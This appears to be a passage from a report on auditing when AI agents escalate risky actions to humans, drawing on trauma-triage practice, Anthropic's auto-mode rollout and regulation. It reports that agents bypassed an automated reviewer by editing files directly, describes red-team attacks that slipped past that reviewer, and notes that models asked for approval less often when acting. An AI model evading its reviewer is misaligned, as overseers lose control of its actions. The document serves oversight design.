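The first column shows whether the threshold is in the right place. If the operator meant to escalate actions with at least a 5% chance of error, and only 1% of those just below the threshold needed a human, the risk scores there are too high and the agent could safely escalate less often. The second column shows how often the agent is confident but wrong. Most of the estimated misses are in this column, but that estimate rests on a single case, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about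 5 to 1,100. Random sampling of the apparently safe actions is therefore still necessary, even with heavier sampling near the threshold.

Pochampally used weighting to check whether agents' tool calls did what the scenario intended. Two reviewers judged 200 calls, weighted to represent 1,133, and estimated that 94% and 96% were right. An automatic rule that required every detail to match accepted only 59% of the calls it could score, mostly because it rejected calls over differences in format. An operator who labels actions automatically should have people check a sample in the same way.

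### Planting test cases

When dangerous actions are rare, an operator can test the agent on tasks known to need a human, in an environment where the agent can't cause damage, and count how many it escalates. If the agent escalates all 59 tasks in such a test, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate on tasks of that kind is below 5%. A random audit would need tens of thousands of cases to establish the same limit.

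The agent has to carry out these tasks, not just answer questions about them. Pochampally compared ten models on the same 48 scenarios in both settings, and every model asked the user less often when it had to act with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when acting. The action was visible only in the judging version, and other details differed too, so the study doesn't show what caused the drop. Rewording a question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points.

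Planted tasks work best in pairs that differ in a single detail, such as whether the agent would move a file to the bin or delete it permanently. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words. It agreed with the annotators on 69% of scenarios, which would have ranked it above eight of the ten models on overall score, but it changed its answer in only 9 of 48 pairs.

Planted cases include only dangers someone has thought of, and these may be easier to spot than real ones, as they seem to have been for Anthropic's reviewer. The people who tune the threshold also shouldn't see all the test cases. When Apollo Research retested that reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A test limited to the old failures would not have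 revealed these new misses.

### Learning from incidents

Incident reports are the best way to learn about dangers that nobody anticipated, and they show the harm that a missed escalation caused. They can't provide a miss rate, because they include only the misses that someone noticed.

Comparing incident reports from two sources can give a rough idea of what is missing. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its own coding agents' runs, and the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and those cases may also be easy for a monitor to detect.

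An operator can estimate the total number of missed escalations from the overlap between two lists of them, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from two catches. Suppose employees report 10 misses, an audit model finds 40, and 8 are on both lists. The model found 8 of the employees' 10 cases, or 80%. If it also finds 80% of all misses, there are about 50 in total, of which the two lists together contain only 42. If both methods overlook inconspicuous misses, as seems likely, the true total is higher.

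### Measures to report together

No single rate is enough to judge an escalation system. The table lists a minimum set of measures, with values from the example of 10 dangerous actions in 10,000. The catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment, and the waiting time assumes one reviewer who works six hours and takes four minutes per request.

| Measure | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
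| Base rate | Audits of escalated and unescalated actions | 0.1% |
| Miss rate | Audits and planted tasks | 17% |
| False-alarm rate | Audits | 0.4% |
| Share of escalations that were needless | Audits of escalated actions | 83% |
| Share of unescalated actions that were misses | Random or weighted audits | 0.02% |
| Reviewer catch rate | Planted requests | 13.6% |
| Waiting time | Logs | 5 minutes on average |

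The reviewer catch rate has the largest effect on how many dangerous actions go ahead. The check sends 8.3 of the 10 dangerous actions to a person, who stops 1.1 of them. Nearly 9 of the 10 therefore go ahead, even though the check itself misses only 17%. The operator should also report how often reviewers refuse safe actions and how long the slowest 5% of requests wait.

Some escalations reach a person who lacks the knowledge to judge them. *Pediatric Trauma Undertriage* uses the term "external undertriage" for a similar error, in which a patient reaches the wrong hospital. An operator could count misdirected escalations separately, because they would otherwise look correct.

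Each rate should come with the number of cases behind it and the reference standard. Yang and colleagues recommend publishing any miss rate with the limits stated in the user's request and the information available to the checker. In their tests, stating limits in the request greatly reduced misses.

The operator should then break the rates down by severity, kind of task and group of users. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode's miss rate was 81% overall but 93% for deleting old software-generated files, where agents often bypassed the reviewer by editing files directly. In trauma care, too, patients who had fallen from a low height made up 14% of those treated under the former Swedish criteria, but Linder and colleagues found that they accounted for 18 of the 50 misses (36%).

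Miss rates are harder to estimate for small groups. In the later Swedish study by Holmberg and colleagues, the triage criteria missed 6 of the 9 severely injured children (67%), compared with 41 of the 154 older patients (27%). Nine children are too few to establish the true rate, but the gap is large enough to justify checking more children's cases. An operator who finds a similar gap for new users or a small team should audit more of that group's actions, because a random sample could take months to include enough of them.

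## Auditing thresholds and controlling changes to them

Error rates are useful only if someone reviews them and has the authority to act on them. The American College of Surgeons requires trauma centres to provide for both the review and the authority, and its standards are detailed enough for operators of AI agents to borrow from.

### How a trauma centre audits its triage

The audit starts with a registry, a database of every patient who meets a national definition of a trauma case. A hospital needs one full-time registrar for every 400 to 600 patients a year, so a centre with 1,200 needs two or three. The registrars must complete at least 80% of records within 60 days of the patient's discharge, and the hospital must check data quality every quarter.

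The hospital then reviews its over- and under-triage rates and, separately, whether staff followed the criteria for calling the trauma team. An under-triage rate alone can't show whether the criteria were poor or staff overlooked them. In the Swiss hospital, most misses happened because staff overlooked the criteria.

Some cases need individual review, including every trauma death and every injured patient admitted to a nonsurgical service. The trauma medical director must review a nonsurgical admission if the patient had an injury score above 9 or had no consultation with a surgeon or the trauma service. Nonsurgical admissions probably include many under-triaged patients, so the hospital is checking for misses among patients for whom nobody raised an alarm.

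The director is a surgeon who leads the trauma programme and chairs its review committee. Each trauma surgeon must attend at least half of the committee's meetings. The director can change policies, deal with problems in other departments and decide which doctors take part in trauma care. When the audit finds a problem, the hospital must document its response and measure whether the improvement lasted.

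The American College of Surgeons limits this local power. A hospital can add criteria for its most serious trauma alert but can't drop any of the eight on the national list. Seven describe the patient, such as a gunshot wound to the chest, and the eighth is the emergency physician's discretion.

Every three years, a team of outside trauma specialists visits the hospital, reads patient records and interviews staff. A hospital that meets every standard gets a three-year certificate. One that fails up to three lesser standards gets a one-year certificate and has to correct the problems. One that fails more than three lesser standards, or any critical one, gets no certificate.

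The requirement to review triage errors is a lesser standard, while the one for the surgeon's arrival time is critical. A hospital that never calculated its under-triage rate could therefore still get a one-year certificate if it met nearly all the other standards. Hospitals also apply for the visit and fill in a questionnaire beforehand, which gives them time to prepare. But the visitors read the records themselves, so they don't have to rely on the hospital's summary.

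### Whether auditing reduces errors

The evidence that audits reduce triage errors is weak. Carenzo and colleagues tracked over-triage and under-triage in Novara for seven years and found no significant overall change in either. Over-triage of trauma patients fell from 13.0% to 7.6%, the only significant reduction for any type of call. Under-triage of trauma patients rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, which was not significant.

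This doesn't show that audits fail. The researchers describe seven years of measurement, but no audit committee, no changes to the criteria and no comparison region. Under-triage was also so low from the start that a real improvement would have been hard to detect.

The Novara figures show why a registry needs quality checks. The reported rate of under-triage among cancer patients fell from 95.74% in 2005 to 0.56% in 2006, but the 2005 figure is probably a recording or printing error. An operator who sees a similarly abrupt change in an agent's miss rate should check the log before changing the threshold.

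An audit can uncover problems that a committee can act on. In the French Alps registry, for example, Bouzat and colleagues found 403 patients whose emergency physician had been at the scene but hadn't used the grading scale. However, the study compared graded with ungraded patients, not the years before and after an audit began, so it can't show what effect the audit had.

An operator should therefore use audits to find out what to change. The programme for injured children, for example, counted its misses and also added a second check, which reduced them.

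### Owner, tolerances and log

An agent's escalation policy needs a named owner who can change the threshold and stop the agent. As Jarmak points out, if nobody owns a decision, nobody is accountable for the verdict when it's escalated. The owner shouldn't also run the audit, for the same reason that trauma centres bring in outsiders.

The owner should write down a tolerance for each error before seeing the results. The table shows a policy for the agent that cleans up branches. The numbers are illustrative.

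| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of developer tools, with a named deputy |
| Actions covered | Deleting or overwriting anything on a shared server |
| Threshold | Escalate if the chance of error is 0.5% or more |
| Tolerance for misses | 10% of the actions that needed a human |
| Tolerance for needless escalations | 20 a day, for a team that can judge 30 requests |
| Reference standard | Verdict of a three-person panel, using fixed written instructions |
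| Reverse the latest change if | A deletion runs without a required approval, or requests exceed 30 a day for three days |

The tolerance for needless escalations is set as a number per day so that the team can plan its time. Jarmak similarly argues that a percentage isn't an operating policy unless it comes with the expected number of cases that humans will handle.

For each action, the software should log the agent's risk score, the threshold in force, any triggers that applied, and the versions of the model, instructions and permission rules. Without a record of the threshold, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the policy or followed a bad one. If a person made the decision, the log should also include their answer, their reasons and how long they took. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) includes a similar rule for recording approvals,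 rejections and the reasons for intervening.

Users can also change the policy without noticing. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes how approvals work in Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a later command looks suspicious. Each permanent approval changes the threshold slightly, so an operator should log it and give it an expiry date.

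*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may mean an operator can safely automate them. Relying on approvals is risky if people approve by reflex. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Even if they approved every safe command, they would be only 1.16 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. An operator should have a panel check a sample of the approved actions before automating actions of that kind.

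### When to review and when to re-test

The review timetable can follow the trauma centre's. The team would look at each known miss within a week, calculate both error rates every month, check the quality of the log every quarter, and bring in an outside reviewer once a year. A team whose agents take only a few hundred actions a month should calculate the rates less often, because monthly rates would mostly reflect chance.

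Some changes shouldn't wait for the next review:

- a new model, or a new version of the current one
- a new tool or wider access
- new users, or a new kind of work
- new instructions for the agent or its automated reviewer
- a large change in the number of requests per reviewer

Jarmak recommends recalibrating after most of these, and comparing people's verdicts with the monitor's separately for each risk level and monitor version. An average across two versions could hide that the newer one is worse.

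The operator might not control when the model changes, because the supplier can update it. One company described in IMDA's framework has a central team that watches for model changes and manages updates, rather than leaving this to the agent's users. Running a small set of planted tasks every night would help such a team notice unannounced updates.

The operator should also audit the reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. It also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ from the norm. The operator should not assume that outliers are wrong, because in Anthropic's experiment the 14% who refused the dangerous command were the outliers. Planted requests are a better test because the operator already knows the right answer.

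### Trying out a change and reversing it

In the earlier example, raising the threshold from a 5% to a 10% chance of error would end escalation for 100 actions a day. The team can keep escalating them for ten working days while the software records what the new threshold would have done. A panel then labels the 1,000 cases. If 70 were wrong, the owner learns, without the trial causing any harm, that the change would let through about seven errors a day.

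Next, the owner can apply the new threshold to a small group of users. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends such trial groups so that an untested change doesn't reach every agent at once. But a trial without incidents is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 causes serious damage, there is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 actions in a trial will cause any.

If the results are bad, the operator should reverse the change quickly and completely. *The CASE Framework* treats code, prompts and policies as a single unit that the software restores automatically. Restoring only the old threshold could leave it paired with a new model whose risk scores mean something different. The operator should also cancel any permanent approvals that users gave during the trial.

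Reversing a threshold change doesn't undo actions the agent took under it, such as deleting a branch. There may also be too few reviewers to return to a stricter threshold, because the number of requests would rise to its old level and the people who used to answer them may have moved to other work. The owner should keep enough reviewers available until the trial is over.

### Auto mode becomes the default

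On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in auto mode by default from 14 August. Its own staff already used auto mode by default, and customers had been able to choose it for months. This sequence resembles a staged trial, although customers who choose a feature may differ from those who receive it by default.

The change mostly affected people who had never chosen a mode, and the automated reviewer replaced their approval prompts. Users who had chosen another default might see one prompt asking whether to switch, and a default pinned by a user or Team administrator stayed in place. Users who had set their sessions to skip all checks therefore didn't move automatically, although they had the most to gain. Anyone could also change mode during a session.

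Customers using Enterprise plans, the API or cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock still had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change, and planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month. Administrators could also turn it off. Individual subscribers got a week's notice, although they are less likely to have anyone who can evaluate the evidence for them.

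Anthropic published more evidence than most companies do when they change a default setting. The table compares that evidence with the additional evidence an outside verifier would probably have asked for.

| Question | What Anthropic published | What a verifier would also need |
|---|---|---|
| How many dangers does it miss? | 11% of dangerous commands in an experiment, and 7% of synthetic attacks | The miss rate in a random sample of ordinary work |
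| How often does it block safe actions? | A block in about 10% of sessions at one company, Gusto | The share of those blocks that were needless |
| Is there less harm in real use? | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged manual ones | The share of sessions flagged in each mode |
| Do people get more done? | About 25% more proposed code changes from Team and Enterprise users of auto mode | A comparison with similar users, ideally chosen at random |
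| When would the company reverse the change? | How users can opt out | The result that would make Anthropic restore the old default |

Anthropic published the reviewer's error rates in March and modified the reviewer before the August announcement. The announcement didn't repeat the rates, so users couldn't tell whether they still applied. Anthropic did warn that the 7% was not a miss rate for real work.

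Anthropic also hired outsiders, including Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, for some of the tests. These two attacked the system and reported what got through, which is testing rather than verification. A trauma verifier chooses which records to read and can withhold the certificate, but nobody outside Anthropic had comparable power over the new default.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on the same plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for their organizations. The company says it used its Claude Code findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data are specific to Claude Code. People use the other apps for different work and with different tools, so Anthropic should have published separate error rates for them when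 it extended the default.

Some customers had already made their own exceptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at Gusto who checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both kept the default for most work and set stricter rules for actions that are hard to undo or affect others. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, so their accounts don't show how often other users take such precautions.

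### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

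The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies branches would probably not count as high-risk, but one that shortlists job applicants probably would.

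Under European Union rules, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The provision doesn't specify whether moving an escalation threshold would count as a significant change. A dated record of each change will make that question much easier for an operator to answer.

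Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a voluntary framework in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*), and IMDA updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and training for the people who give it. If no reviewer is available, the system should deny the action. The framework also recommends that organisations define which changes trigger a review, because changing one agent can affect others connected to it.

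The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, so having a reviewer who approves everything may not be enough to count as human involvement. The UK's data protection regulator has also commented on AI agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

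Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the Singapore framework's section on human oversight and the American framework set no maximum for missed escalations, needless escalations or the number of requests a reviewer may receive. The only number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Reid and colleagues come closest to a workload limit by recommending a capacity budget for each reviewer, but their report for the Australian government makes no policy recommendations.

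A workload rule would be feasible. The College already has one, a ratio of registrars to patients, although it covers the people who audit triage rather than those who perform it. A regulator could start by requiring operators to publish the maximum number of requests each reviewer gets per day and how they chose it.

### Public limits or local discretion

A public limit on errors makes it harder for an operator to quietly relax its threshold when reviewers are busy, and lets customers compare suppliers. The main argument against a public limit is that different kinds of work need different limits. A single limit would also encourage operators to stop improving once they met it.

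Operators may also be tempted to meet a limit by changing the measurement instead of the agent. Suppose an agent has 20 misses among 10,000 unescalated actions, a share of 0.2%. If the operator also counts 90,000 harmless file reads, the share falls to 0.02%, although the agent is no safer. Adding harmless actions doesn't change the miss rate, but an operator can lower it by narrowing the definition of a case that needed a human.

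A new definition can be legitimate even when it improves the reported results. Bouzat and colleagues reported under-triage by the College's definition and by a local one, which counted a severely injured patient in a small hospital as a miss only if the patient later needed a transfer or died there. For the same graded patients, under-triage was 17.6% by the College's definition and 8.5% by the local one. The local definition makes sense in a mountain region where small hospitals can treat some severe injuries well, but it also makes the network look better. Because both figures were published, readers can judge for themselves.

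The best compromise for agents is probably close to what the College does now. Regulators or industry bodies would set the definitions and a short list of mandatory triggers, and would require operators to publish both error rates. Each operator would set its own tolerances and could add triggers to the list but not remove any. An operator that changed a definition would have to report its rates under both the old and new definitions for a while. Numerical limits could follow for narrow kinds of action, such as payments, once enough operators had published comparable rates.

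### Who is responsible for a miss

An audit of a harmful action should continue even after it finds that a person approved the action. Otherwise, an operator could send reviewers far more requests than they can judge and blame them for every miss. The engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that users are ultimately responsible for what happens, which is a sensible attitude for someone who checks each command on live systems by hand but a poor basis for an audit.

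Trauma centres review the whole course of care. The American College of Surgeons requires them to classify each death by whether there was an opportunity for improvement. A death qualifies if the patient might have survived under optimal conditions, if staff departed from protocol in a way that may have done harm, or if someone's care was poor. The director can remove a doctor from trauma care, but reviewers can also find a fault in the system even when every doctor performed well.

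An audit of an agent should likewise assign each miss to whoever can prevent the next one.

| What went wrong | Who should fix it |
|---|---|
| The risk score was too low, so nobody saw the action | The owner of the threshold |
| A mandatory trigger applied but didn't fire | The team that maintains the software |
| A reviewer approved the action after 50 other requests that day | Whoever sets the reviewers' workload |
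| The request didn't mention that colleagues owned the branches | Whoever designs the requests |
| The supplier changed the model without telling the operator | The supplier, and whoever negotiated the contract |

Contracts matter for the last row because the operator may be unable to see what the supplier has changed. IMDA advises organisations to settle security and performance obligations in advance, and to reconsider the deployment if the gaps are too large.

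Reviewers can still be at fault, for example if they approve a deletion despite a clear warning that colleagues will lose work. To check whether other reviewers would make the same mistake, the operator can plant the same request in their ordinary work. If most of them approve it too, disciplining the first reviewer won't prevent similar mistakes.
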